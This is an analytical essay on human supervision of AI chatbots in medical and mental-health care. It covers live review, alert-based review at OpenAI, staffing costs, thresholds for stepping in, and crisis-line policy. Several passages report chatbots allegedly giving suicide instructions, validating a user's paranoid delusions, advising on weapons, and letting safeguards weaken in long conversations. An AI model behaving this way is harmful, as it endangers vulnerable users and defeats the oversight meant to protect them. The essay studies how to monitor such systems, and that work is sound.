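Brodeur and colleagues describe their study as the first to test a language model on real urgent care patients while a dedicated physician supervised. Live supervision has been somewhat more common in mental health. Olisaeloka and colleagues' review reports that trained counsellors supervised the replies of a chatbot called VCounselor in real time throughout its sessions. Clinicians monitored conversations on Limbic Care, which Britain's National Health Service used alongside group therapy, and human moderators monitored those on Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot.

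Reports of such services do not always make clear how much of the conversations anyone read. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot in which students used a chatbot as part of group therapy under "continuous human oversight". Therapists could monitor the exchanges, and software was meant to alert them to potentially harmful content or any mention of self-harm or abuse, but it never sent an alert. This is mildly reassuring if the therapists were reading the conversations. If they were relying on the alerts, students might still have received bad advice that the software did not recognise. A service that reports continuous oversight should state what share of the messages a person read.

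Voice services have mostly taken a different approach. Hippocratic AI, an American company, designed its telephone agents to hand patients over to nurses. Brodeur and colleagues note that these agents do only low-risk, non-diagnostic work. Limiting the tasks reduces the harm a missed problem can do, but a patient reaches a nurse only if someone or something recognises the need.

A handover during a call is also awkward for the nurse. A ten-minute conversation between the patient and the AI at 150 words a minute produces a 1,500-word transcript, which takes an average reader more than six minutes to read. The nurse has to choose between keeping the patient waiting, relying on a summary by the AI that has just run into difficulty, and asking the patient to start again. A nurse who had been listening all along would avoid these problems, but she could follow only one call at a time and would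 have to listen at the speed of the conversation.

### How many people it takes

The Boston arrangement used more physicians' time than having no AI, because one physician watched the patient talk to AMIE and led the debrief before another saw the patient. This is sensible for a first safety study, though Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that it is resource-intensive. It is also stricter than the way hospitals supervise clinicians in training. Google Research likens AMIE's supervisor to a physician overseeing such trainees, but residents at the same clinic saw urgent care patients themselves and settled the final plan with a senior physician. If AMIE works at the level of a resident, as its supervisors thought, a clinic might eventually supervise it similarly. In the simulations with g-AMIE, where a physician checked only the medical advice, oversight took less time than a consultation.

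Alan's doctors supervised Mo alongside their ordinary work, and they had few conversations to supervise. Mo was available for 14 hours a day, and 340 patients began a conversation with it in 21 days, or just over one an hour. Including conversations that only humans handled, the service received about five an hour, though the study's figures exclude some conversations, such as those with photographs or documents attached. At this volume, doctors can easily rate four messages within 15 minutes. The study doesn't show how well they would do with ten times as many conversations, and Lizée and colleagues list the effect on doctors' workload among the questions for future research.

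Therabot gives a better idea of what a busy service would need. If each exchange came to about 150 words, as assumed earlier, reading 27,500 of them would take about 290 hours. Over the eight weeks that participants had access, this is nearly a full-time job for one person. But participants wrote at all hours, so reading each message within an hour would require someone on duty at all times. That takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, and they would be idle for most of their shifts. With 1,000 participants instead of 106, the reading would occupy about nine full-time staff, and with 100,000, about 850.

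Participants used Therabot for more than six hours each on average, so a supervisor who watched every chat live, as in Boston, would have spent about 640 hours, more than twice as long as reading the transcripts.

People who favour human oversight do not expect anyone to keep reading every message. Jacobson told the podcast that a public version of Therabot would have less oversight than the trial, with software flagging what a person should see. In *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, he asks the agency to approve chatbots that have human oversight and an audit trail. He opposes requiring a clinician's prescription to use them, because there are too few clinicians. Olisaeloka and colleagues also think that reading every message is unlikely to work outside research, and suggest using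 software to pick out higher-risk conversations.

The workload would then depend on how many alerts the software raised, which is hard to predict from trials that excluded the people most at risk. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an alert, but the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts. The paper recommends testing how much including them would add to the workload.

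It is also unclear what the software should look for. The AI's own uncertainty may not be a useful signal. AMIE estimates how likely each possible diagnosis is during a chat, and Brodeur and colleagues compared these estimates with the final diagnoses. AMIE became more confident as a chat went on, but it was no more accurate when it was more confident. A supervisor who watched only the chats in which AMIE was least sure would have been no more likely to see a wrong diagnosis than one who picked chats at random.

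Random sampling, by contrast, can find any kind of problem but seldom does. If Therabot's team had read 3% of the replies, about the share of calls that Protocall reviews, they would have found, on average, fewer than one of the 13 that needed correcting. They might never have learned that people were asking a therapy chatbot how to treat an infection.

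## Consumer chatbots, where people look only after an alert

Reading everything that 106 people wrote to Therabot was nearly a full-time job. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If each user had ten exchanges a week, and each exchange took 37.5 seconds to read, as assumed earlier, OpenAI would need about 2.3 million full-time readers to read them all. Few users would want a stranger reading their conversations. General chatbots therefore rely on review on alert, in which software reads the conversations first and people read only those it flags.

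Reviewers could not keep up with every worrying message either. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which would be 4.5 million messages a week on the same assumptions. Reviewing each one for a minute would take nearly 1,900 full-time staff, even if the software never raised a false alarm.

### What happens after a flag

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for threats of violence. The company uses several kinds of software to detect warning signs, including language models that reason about what a user has written. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a longer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk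 to other people, and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

OpenAI handles self-harm differently. As of September 2025, it did not report suicidal users to the police, to protect their privacy, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). The company has since added ways to alert someone close to the user.

| What the reviewers are worried about | Whom OpenAI may tell | What that person learns |
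|---|---|---|
| An adult may be at serious risk of self-harm | A friend, relative or carer the adult has chosen | That self-harm came up in a worrying way, with guidance on how to talk about it |
| A teenager may be in acute distress | A parent with a linked account | Only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety |
| A teenager has broken the rules on violence | A parent with a linked account | That OpenAI has closed the account |
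| Someone may be about to harm other people | The police | Information about the user and the possible violence |

Parents and chosen contacts cannot read the chat. The alert about closed accounts dates from July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced plans in August for alerts about eating disorders.

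OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the alert for adults. When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notice, usually aiming to finish in under an hour, but does not approve the chatbot's replies. The review should spare friends many false alarms, but if the chat continues at 80 seconds an exchange, the user could get 45 more replies within the hour.

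The target covers only the review. A friend who is asleep when the notice arrives may not see it until morning, so the intervention latency could be many hours even if every reviewer meets the deadline. The feature also protects only adults whose named contact has accepted. ChatGPT's reviewers don't know the user, unlike the therapists who receive Grow Therapy's alerts, and their main option in a self-harm case is to ask someone else to check in.

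Teenagers similarly depend on their parents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives the teen version to anyone its software judges to be under 18, but parents get alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the teen version and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

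OpenAI is also giving software more power to act without a reviewer. At the end of October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Software can do this at once, which no reviewer can, but it may also cut off a novelist writing a murder scene. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs it looks for.

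In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without the outcomes, readers can infer little about false alarms from the total. The total also does not measure how many dangerous users the software or the reviewers missed.

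### Tumbler Ridge

Individual cases can show how this process fails, but not how often. They usually become public because someone has died or been arrested, and hardly anyone hears about the conversations that ended harmlessly or the alerts that brought help in time.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. In June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's software had flagged her account. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

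O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not gone to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so. People who were at the school have since sued. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that they allege OpenAI's own investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but the team in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI disputes this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the executive named in the complaints had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role in such cases.

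On either account, detection worked, because the software found the conversations and people read them. OpenAI either misjudged how dangerous the user was or, if the plaintiffs are right, denied the people who had judged correctly the authority to act. Faster review would hardly have mattered, since about eight months passed between the flag and the shooting. A live watcher would have read the same words slightly earlier and then faced the same decision under the same rule. It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved, because the local police already knew her, had visited her home several times over mental health concerns, and had once temporarily removed guns.

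After OpenAI closed her account, she opened a second one, which the company's system for spotting banned users missed. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public. In November 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a media report alleging that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If that is true, OpenAI's detection failed the second time. A live watcher could have helped by stopping the chat when it turned to weapons, but only if the watcher happened to be viewing that account among hundreds of millions.

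OpenAI has since loosened its rule. It may now refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means and a time, and O’Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account if it found the account today. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in criterion. It should catch more dangerous users but also send the police to more harmless ones.

The looser rule may have been in force before the shooting, since O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes work on the criteria that had begun "several months ago". If it was, staff who rechecked accounts closed under the old rule might have referred this one in time. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when it made the changes. The minister later said that the company would recheck past cases, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards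 following Solomon meeting*.

### The Raine case

In April 2025, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues count more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. By the end, the chatbot had allegedly given him instructions for a method and offered to help with a suicide note. His parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody ended the conversations or told his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says it urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

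If the allegation about the flags is correct, the software detected the danger and the failure was in the response. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after he died, so a reviewer who had read his messages in April and judged them correctly could not have sent the alert that is now available.

This case supports live supervision much more strongly than Tumbler Ridge does. He stated the danger openly, and someone reading along could have stopped the chat before it reached the alleged instructions. But the conversations went on for months, so a reviewer who responded a day after an early flag might have helped just as much, if she had the power to end the chat or contact his parents.

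### An arrest in Brazil

Rijo describes a case in Brazil that ended in an arrest, with no one killed. A 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

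OpenAI cites the case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. But the outcome doesn't show whether the referral saved the boy's life, because he would have been unharmed anyway if the man never meant to hurt anyone. The lawyer also argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, or what he was answering when he wrote his most alarming lines, whereas someone watching the conversation live would have seen both sides.

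### Harm that builds over weeks

The messages in these three cases were alarming on their own, at least by the time somebody flagged them. Harm that develops slowly may never produce such a message. Morrin and colleagues describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others use the chatbot compulsively, sleep badly, withdraw from people and focus less and less on anything else, though neither they nor the chatbot have written anything overtly unsafe.

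Suppose a man asks a chatbot in March whether his neighbour's hammering is legal. In April he asks why it always starts when he sits down to work, and the chatbot agrees that the timing is striking. By May the chatbot is helping him keep a log of the hammering. A reviewer who opens the chat from 20 May finds a polite discussion of how to lay out a table of dates and times. She would need the conversations from March onward to see how much more certain he has become and how often the chatbot reinforced his suspicion.

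A reviewer probably wouldn't have time to read all 3,000 exchanges, which would take about 31 hours at 37.5 seconds each. If she had to decide within an hour, she could read fewer than 100, or about 3%, and would have to rely on a summary or a search for the rest. A live watcher has the same problem if she watches whichever conversation is open. She would have a better chance if she followed one person for weeks, but therapists who did that with their own clients still predicted almost none of the cases where a client got worse.

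Morrin and colleagues describe a 56-year-old former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT. He had shared conversations online in which the chatbot several times appeared to validate his belief that his mother had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. Nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. But strangers could read some of what a reviewer would have read, and this did not prevent the deaths.

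Companies test their chatbots mostly on short conversations, so slow harm is also easy to miss before release. Many safety tests score a single reply, and newer ones often run to five turns, while harmful spirals can last for hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues cite research in which chatbots usually began to show empathy or talk about their "relationship" with the user only after the second turn, and did so increasingly from then on. A test that scores only the last reply cannot show when this behavior began.

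Long conversations can also weaken the chatbot's own safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI ran a 40-turn test of how its models responded to requests about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI has since replaced both, and says it has made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs across long conversations. In 2023, after its Bing chatbot strayed from its intended tone in long sessions, Microsoft tried the cruder remedy of temporarily limiting session length. Such a limit would not stop the man with the log, because he comes back every evening.

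Software could detect some signs of slow harm without anyone reading the conversations. For example, it could check whether a user who wrote for ten minutes a day in March now writes for three hours, mostly after midnight. ChatGPT's teen version already suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, NBC Palm Springs reports. That rule would miss someone who talks to it for 80 minutes every night for two months. Comparing usage with the user's own past would be more sensitive, but it would also flag students before an exam and parents of newborns.

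Even a complete transcript may not show who is at risk. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, warn that two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. They want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel of their belief and whether they would still consider evidence against it, and to ask later how they slept. They also propose that patients donate their transcripts, with consent, so that researchers can link them to hospital admissions and episodes of self-harm. The linked records would let researchers count the people affected, which they cannot do from individual cases.

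They are also wary of chatbots that abruptly end a conversation when a dangerous subject comes up, and compare this to a therapist walking out of the room. Their evidence comes from psychotherapy, where patients whose treatment ends too early tend to do worse, and from crisis lines, where a lost connection can interrupt help. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. But it is a reason for OpenAI to measure what users do after ChatGPT ends a chat, including whether they come back calmer, open a new account or move to another chatbot.

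### Privacy and the effect of being watched

People tell chatbots things they may have told nobody else. When real danger is rare, most flags are false, so most of the people whose messages a reviewer reads are probably in no danger. Wrongly referring someone to the police does more damage than reading their messages unnecessarily. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type violent threats so that armed police raid that person's home. After Tumbler Ridge, when ministers pressed OpenAI to change its rules, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for openness about how companies handle such cases instead of more reports to the police.

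OpenAI answers that reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. It told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes. Reviewing conversations only after an alert is far less intrusive than live supervision, which would expose every user's conversations to protect a few. Trusted Contact probably addresses the objection best, because users decide in advance who, if anyone, will hear about them.

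Users who know that someone may read their messages might also stop mentioning what the reviewer most needs to see. Gale Lucas and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2014 by having people talk about themselves to a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the character reported less fear of disclosing things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. The Missouri counsellor's callers who suddenly insisted they were fine fit this pattern, as do the Boston patients who may have challenged AMIE less because a physician was reading.

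Participants in the Therabot trial, on the other hand, described symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection while staff were reading every message. They had volunteered for a study and may have thought little about the readers after the first week. None of this evidence settles whether a suicidal person says less to an everyday chatbot after learning that software may alert a reviewer. Even a small effect could matter, because the people with the most to hide from the police or their parents may be the first to hold back, and neither software nor a reviewer can flag what they don't write.

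Privacy concerns also make it harder to count the dangerous chats that alerts miss. If OpenAI sampled unflagged chats at random, as Grow Therapy does, its staff would be reading people's private messages, nearly all of them harmless. OpenAI could avoid this by using test accounts to simulate dangerous conversations or by reviewing transcripts that users donate.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging these safety systems. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September 2026 to hand over information about its practices and its chatbot's exchanges with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these systems are those who make money from them. CIPPIC,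 a Canadian law clinic, points out that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle what a company must do once its software detects alarming behaviour. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. A miss rate would be harder to report than a count of referrals, because someone would have to look for the conversations that nobody flagged.

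## When to step in and when to keep watching

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether the company should report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. Someone watching a chat live may have to make a similar decision alone, before the next reply appears. But she usually has milder options than calling the police, and most of them do little damage if she is wrong.

### From a note to an ambulance

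The table lists a supervisor's options, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Option | With a trainee or crisis worker | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Note it for later | Discuss it after the session | Report it to the developers, or raise it with the user in a debrief |
| Prompt privately | Speak through an earpiece or put text on a screen | Send the model a note that the user can't see |
| Add a correction | Join the session and speak to the client | Write or speak to the user, as a Boston physician did when AMIE got a date wrong |
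| Take over | Replace the trainee | Replace the AI, as Alan's doctors had to do after hiding one of Mo's messages |
| End the conversation | Stop the session | Close the chat, as AMIE's supervisors could |
| Send emergency help | Call an ambulance, the police or a mobile crisis team | The same, if the service knows where the user is |

A note for later doesn't help the current user unless someone also corrects the mistake with them. The mildest way to change the conversation is to send the model a private prompt. For example, if a chatbot has recommended ibuprofen without asking what other medicines the user takes, the supervisor could tell the model to ask, and the user would see only the follow-up question.

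A supervisor has two more options with an AI that she wouldn't have with a trainee who is speaking aloud. She can hold back a message, if messages need her approval, or delay the chatbot's next reply by a minute while she thinks. The delay keeps the chatbot from making things worse, but it doesn't affect what the user does in the meantime.

The order in the table depends on the user's situation. Ending a chat with AMIE a few days before an appointment does the patient little harm, because a doctor will see them anyway. But a suicidal person whose chat is ended at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, so taking over the chat would be milder than ending it.

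Emergency help also depends on finding the person. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed four years of reports from centres in the 988 network. In about one in seven of the 38,759 cases where the centres sent emergency services, nobody could locate the caller. A chatbot company that knows only a user's email address and approximate location could fail to find people more often.

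### A threshold for acting

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a probability $p$ that the user will come to harm unless she steps in. If she steps in and there was no danger, the cost is that of a needless interruption, $C_n$. If she keeps watching and the danger was real, the cost is that of a missed harm, $C_m$. Stepping in therefore costs $(1-p)C_n$ on average, and watching costs $pC_m$. Stepping in is the better choice when

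$$p > \frac{C_n}{C_n + C_m}$$

If a missed harm is 50 times worse than a needless interruption, the threshold for stepping in is a 1/51 chance of harm, or about 2%. The threshold rises to about 9% if a missed harm is ten times worse, and falls to about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times worse.

A supervisor who always stepped in at exactly the 2% threshold would interrupt about 50 people needlessly for each one she protected. Her manager would see that she was nearly always wrong, even though her interruptions did as much good as harm.

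The formula applies when the supervisor has only one way to step in and it always works. Suppose instead that she can either take over or privately prompt the AI to ask a question. A needless question is a loss of 1 unit, a needless takeover is a loss of 10, and a missed harm is a loss of 500. The question prevents the harm half the time, and the takeover prevents it nine times in ten.

If the supervisor can only take over, she should do so when the probability of harm is above 2.2%. If she can also prompt the AI, she should prompt it between 0.4% and 4.3%, and take over only above that. She acts earlier but takes over less readily because, in that range, prompting has most of the benefit of taking over and a tenth of the downside. Supervisors who have only a stop button must choose between a drastic step and doing nothing.

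### When the numbers are guesses

No supervisor can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk by reading a chat, so supervisors can't reliably apply a 2% threshold. The therapists who foresaw only one of 40 deteriorations had weeks of contact with their clients, while a supervisor may have five minutes.

Written stop criteria can spare a supervisor some of this guesswork. A service could study past transcripts to estimate how often different situations lead to harm, then tell supervisors which ones require them to step in. For example, a supervisor can check whether a user has mentioned chest pain and the chatbot has not told him to seek urgent care. Under AMIE's criterion of "potential for clinical harm", she still has to estimate the risk herself.

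People can also disagree about how bad a missed harm is compared with a needless interruption, and this can change which supervisor does best. The next table uses the earlier example of the supervisor who reads 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, assuming she interrupts whenever she flags a message and each correct interruption prevents the harm. Both kinds of error are measured in units of one needless interruption.

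| How she flags | Total cost if a miss is 50 times worse | Total cost if a miss is 1,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Reluctantly (42 catches, 100 false alarms) | 3,000 | 58,100 |
| In between (80 catches, 1,998 false alarms) | 2,998 | 21,998 |
| Readily (95 catches, 9,990 false alarms) | 10,240 | 14,990 |

If a miss is 50 times worse than an unnecessary interruption, a supervisor who flags readily does more harm than having no supervisor, because she interrupts nearly 10,000 harmless conversations. She is the best of the four if a miss is 1,000 times worse. The two supervisors in the middle are almost exactly tied at 50 times, although one catches nearly twice as many problems as the other. People who disagree about whether a supervisor is too cautious may therefore be disagreeing about how bad an interruption is.

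The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the supervisor estimates a 5% chance of danger, which is above the 2% threshold, but the answer to one more question would show whether the danger is real. Waiting for it would avoid a needless interruption in the 95% of cases where there is no danger. If a miss is 50 times worse than an interruption, waiting is better unless a real danger has at least a 38% chance of causing the harm before the answer arrives. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, that cutoff falls to 2%.

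A supervisor can safely wait a minute to learn why a man wants to skip tomorrow's tablet, but not when someone may have just taken an overdose. Waiting helps her learn more only if somebody asks the user. If she stays silent and hopes the user will explain, she may use up the time she has to act. Even when asked, a user who fears the police may give a false answer.

### The 988 Lifeline's policy

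Counsellors on the 988 line make such decisions every day. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), revised in June 2024, gives them steps to follow in order rather than a probability. They must ask about suicide in every conversation. If someone has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor must assess the person's desire to die, intent, capability of acting on it, and "buffers" such as reasons for living.

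If the risk is imminent, the counsellor must try to work with the person on staying safe, using the least invasive measure that will achieve this. The counsellor may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety or an attempt is already in progress. In either case, the counsellor must then send help.

The supplemental guide to the policy shows that counsellors still have to use a lot of judgement. Someone sitting on a ledge or holding a gun may already have "taken action" towards suicide, but 988 Lifeline still expects the counsellor to try talking first if that might reduce the risk.

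A supervisor must be reachable whenever the centre is open, and ideally approves any request for emergency services before the counsellor makes it. Supervisors must also review every case in which the centre sent emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something milder would have worked. The policy does not require them to review cases in which a counsellor decided against sending anyone. A centre that did only the required reviews would therefore learn more about its needless interventions than about the times it should have intervened but didn't.

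The policy was due for review by 27 May 2026. 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page lists no version later than the 2024 one.

The Lifeline defines imminent risk as a person being "likely" to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon if nobody acts. If "likely" means more than half, this is far above 2%. The Lifeline clearly does not believe that a needless police visit is as bad as a preventable death, which is what a 50% threshold for sending the police would imply. The high threshold makes more sense given that the counsellor is already preventing some of the harm by talking to the caller. The police then have to prevent enough of the remaining harm to justify the damage they may do.

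A chatbot's supervisor often can't take the middle step of working with the user on a safety plan, because she is watching silently. She must either take over from the AI or rely on it to make the plan. Taking over may be the least invasive measure available, because it lets a person seek the user's agreement before anyone calls for help.

### What workers did on 491 dangerous calls

Gould and colleagues recorded what crisis workers did when they thought a caller was at imminent risk. In 2012, workers at eight centres filled in a form after each such call, and 132 workers reported on 491 calls. On 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one measure, such as making a safety plan, involving a friend or getting rid of the means. On 24.6%, the worker sent emergency services without the caller's agreement. Some calls count towards both figures, because a caller might agree to one measure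 and refuse another.

On 39.1% of the calls, the workers judged that the danger had fallen enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. An attempt was already in progress on 99 calls, and the workers sent emergency services on 76 of those (77%), 47 times without consent. That is about twice the 37.9% rate in the earlier study of callers who had just tried to kill themselves, which took place before the Lifeline had a policy on imminent risk. The policy may well have contributed to the increase, but the two studies used different workers and centres, so it may not explain the whole difference.

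Workers acted without the caller's consent on 18% of calls where the caller was engaged in the conversation and on 54% where the caller was not. A good connection may make coercion unnecessary, or the people in most danger may be the hardest to connect with. Both are probably true, since workers also rated the least engaged callers as being at the highest risk.

Volunteers acted without the caller's consent more often than paid staff did (42.7% of calls versus 23.7%), although their callers' risk profiles did not differ noticeably. The volunteers averaged 6.6 hours a week on the phones and the staff 28.5. Gould and colleagues suggest that people who handle more calls become more confident and learn more alternatives to a rescue, but acknowledge that these workers may also become too comfortable with danger.

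We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because the researchers had no way to check what happened to the callers. Asking people in such danger to consent to a follow-up was neither ethical nor practical, so all the information comes from the workers. A worker who wrongly decided that a caller was safe would have recorded the call as a success.

Even knowing who survived would not fully show whether stepping in helped. A caller who lived after a police visit might also have lived without one, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers could learn something by comparing similar callers whose workers made different decisions, but they would need the follow-up information that this study lacked.

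Later figures suggest that workers' behaviour has not changed much. Drapeau reports that centres sent emergency services without consent on 24.8% of 66,209 imminent-risk calls between late 2019 and 2023. Across all calls, they sent emergency services about 2% of the time, with or without consent. But rates have varied widely between centres. Among four that supplied data for 2007, one sent help on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Some centres may receive more suicidal callers, but a gap that wide suggests that their staff also had different thresholds for sending help.

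### Interrupting a therapist

Guidance for supervisors of therapy is often less specific than the 988 policy. The Victorian Government's *Live supervision*, guidance for people who work with children and families in Australia, describes a supervisor as "intervening only when helpful" but doesn't explain when that is. Böhm and colleagues make the more practical suggestion that instructors and trainees agree beforehand on when help is needed, and talk afterwards about how the trainee experienced it. They think that knowing an instructor can prevent a serious mistake gives trainees confidence, but that an interruption at a tense moment can make them very insecure.

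The number of interruptions may matter more than the method. Moorehouse and Carr (1999), in *The correlates of phone-in frequency, duration and the number of suggestions made*, studied supervisors who telephoned family therapists during sessions. In sessions with five or fewer calls, clients cooperated more, but therapists collaborated less with them. The length of the calls made no significant difference to clients' cooperation. There was also a trend for clients to cooperate more after calls with four or more suggestions. These results would favour saving up several points for one call, but supervisors probably phoned more often when a session was already going badly.

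Lloyd-Hazlett and Heyward (2016), in *Ego Development and Student Counselors’ Phenomenological Experiences in Live Supervision*, cite an experiment with 65 novice counsellors in which it made little difference whether the supervisor walked in, telephoned, called the counsellor out at a set time or did not interrupt at all. Bistline, in *The impact of live supervision on the family therapist's level of immediacy*, similarly found no significant change in therapists' anxiety or responsiveness between the two minutes before a phone call and the two minutes after. That study included only six therapists, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

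Clients seem to tolerate interruptions but do not always understand them. Lloyd-Hazlett and Heyward describe a study of 394 cases in which counsellors found live supervision more helpful than their clients did, and some clients were confused about who was doing what. A chatbot user could easily have the same problem if a doctor's message appears in the same window and typeface as the AI's.

Supervisors also have reason to hold back because trainees need independence. In a survey of 160 trainee family therapists, the trainees welcomed help at first but came to find it intrusive as they gained experience. In *Two Models of Live Supervision*, Roberts (2025) compared training in which a supervisor directs the trainee with training in which the whole team collaborates, and found that the collaborative model encouraged trainees to take more responsibility for their learning.

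None of this applies to a chatbot, which doesn't gain confidence from solving a problem alone or lose it when corrected. A supervisor might let a trainee struggle for five minutes so that the trainee learns to recover, but she has no such reason to let an AI struggle. She should consider only how interrupting affects the user and how much of her time it takes.

### The case for acting early

988 Lifeline's statement on police involvement (2024) gives three reasons for sometimes overriding a caller's wishes. People thinking of suicide are typically ambivalent, and someone who phones a suicide prevention line seems to have some wish to live. Severe distress can prevent people from seeing alternatives. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

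The first reason is weaker for chatbots, because someone who mentions suicide while asking ChatGPT for help with an essay has not sought out a service that promises to prevent suicide. The other two reasons apply to that person as much as to a caller.

Crisis workers have also failed by doing too little, as with the 33 callers whose suicide attempts were under way while observers listened. Delay also makes a chatbot's mistake harder to undo. A supervisor who corrects a wrong dose at once has only one sentence to retract, but ten minutes later the user may have asked three more questions that assume the dose was right.

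Slow harm is another reason to act early. The man who kept a log of his neighbour's hammering may never write a message that justifies a takeover. In the example with two options, a supervisor who thought each message carried a 1% risk would never see one reach the 4.3% needed for a takeover. But 1% is enough to justify a private prompt, such as telling the AI to ask the man what else might explain the timing.

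### The case for restraint

Police can injure or even kill the people they are sent to protect. The 988 Lifeline now requires centres to teach counsellors about this risk and about the discrimination that Black, Indigenous, LGBTQ and disabled people in particular face from the police. An ambulance or a hospital stay can also leave a person with a large bill, which is especially harmful if money problems contributed to the crisis.

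How people experience such a visit depends heavily on who turns up. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, one person describes officers who beat and handcuffed them, and two other officers who spoke to them as "a vulnerable, scared person". Most of the paper's accounts of ambulance crews are positive. A supervisor who can send an ambulance without police may therefore be able to step in when the probability of harm is lower.

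Trans Lifeline's report *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that crisis lines that can send police compromise the safety, privacy and autonomy of people seeking help. Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by trans people, is campaigning for change, but the 988 Lifeline itself accepts that involuntary interventions can cause trauma and deter people from seeking help again.

People who have never called may stay away too. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. The poll did not measure how many of them would avoid calling for these reasons. A supervisor who considers only the conversation in front of her will overlook this possible harm, because it affects people she never hears from.

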